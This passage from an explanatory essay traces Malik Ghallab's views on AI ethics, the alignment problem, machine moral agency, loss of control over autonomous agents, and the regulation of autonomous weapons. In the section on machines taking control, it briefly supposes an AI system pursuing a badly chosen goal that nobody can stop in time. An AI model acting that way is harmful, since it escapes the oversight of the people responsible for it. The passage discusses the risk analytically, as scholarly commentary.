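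In the report's last chapter, Ghallab broadened his criticism of ethics codes, arguing that most work on AI ethics concentrates on data, and so on individual matters such as privacy, bias and copyright. He thought this work neglected AI's effects on social cohesion, the rule of law and democracy. For example, if machines take over skilled and satisfying jobs, the people who held them may lose income, and society may come to treat them as superfluous.

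Ghallab also became less confident about what scientists can do. In 2019 he wrote that they did not fully control AI's direction but were not powerless. By 2024 he called academic research's influence on the direction of technology marginal. He still thought scientists had a special duty to study risks and tell the public about them.

Ghallab cited books on the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and Brian Christian, and doubted that engineers could align machines with human values by design. A machine would have to learn our values from what we specify or from how we behave, and our behaviour is inconsistent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights sets out some shared values, but governments regularly violate them.

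This argument does more to show that alignment is difficult than that it is impossible. Children also learn values from adults who don't live up to them, and a machine could in principle learn that people fall short of standards they sincerely hold. Ghallab claimed only that success was uncertain. He thought it even more doubtful that the world could pause AI development until the problem was solved. This limits how far he can take the precautionary principle, which he did not expect to stop the field, though it might stop a particular product.

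Ghallab found the idea of machines making their own moral choices even less credible, because machines have no desires or feelings that would give such choices meaning. Responsibility for designing and using AI therefore stays with people.

Ghallab returns to earlier interests in two preprints on the LAAS-CNRS list. One, from 2026, is about what AI calls into question in education. The other, listed under 2027, is about whether science should be neutral or committed, a question he answered in 2019 in favour of commitment.

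### Machines taking control

In the 2019 paper, Ghallab listed "unfounded fears" that the public had about AI, including the "currently improbable" prospect of machines with intentions, emotions or consciousness that might take control of humans.

He has not withdrawn that remark in the 2024 report's discussion of risks or in his most recent statement on the subject, the abstract of his February 2026 seminar. But his view of control has changed. In *The Alignment Problem in AI*, Ghallab (2026) gave "low controllability" as one reason AI's safety problems differ from those of other technical systems. He called ethical alignment an open problem and said that autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had made it more critical.

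Ghallab's 2019 remark conflated the question of whether machines could have minds of their own with the question of whether people could lose control of them. His position on machine minds was much the same in 2024. He now sees loss of control as a serious unsolved problem, though the abstract does not mention machines taking over. The two questions can have different answers because a system with no desires can still do damage if it pursues a badly chosen goal and nobody can stop it in time.

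### Rules for autonomous weapons

In the 2019 paper, Ghallab praised an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons and wanted studies and regulations to follow it. He noted that international arms trade agreements did not cover digital weapons such as drones. In his 2024 report, he complained that there was still no international agreement and that the most powerful nations remained firmly opposed. UN talks on these weapons began in Geneva in 2014, so his estimate of decades does not look exaggerated on this subject.

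Enforcement may be even harder because, as Ghallab pointed out in 2019, armies can easily adapt commercial AI, which makes controls like those used for nuclear weapons impracticable. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, but software that guides a delivery drone may need few changes to guide an armed one.
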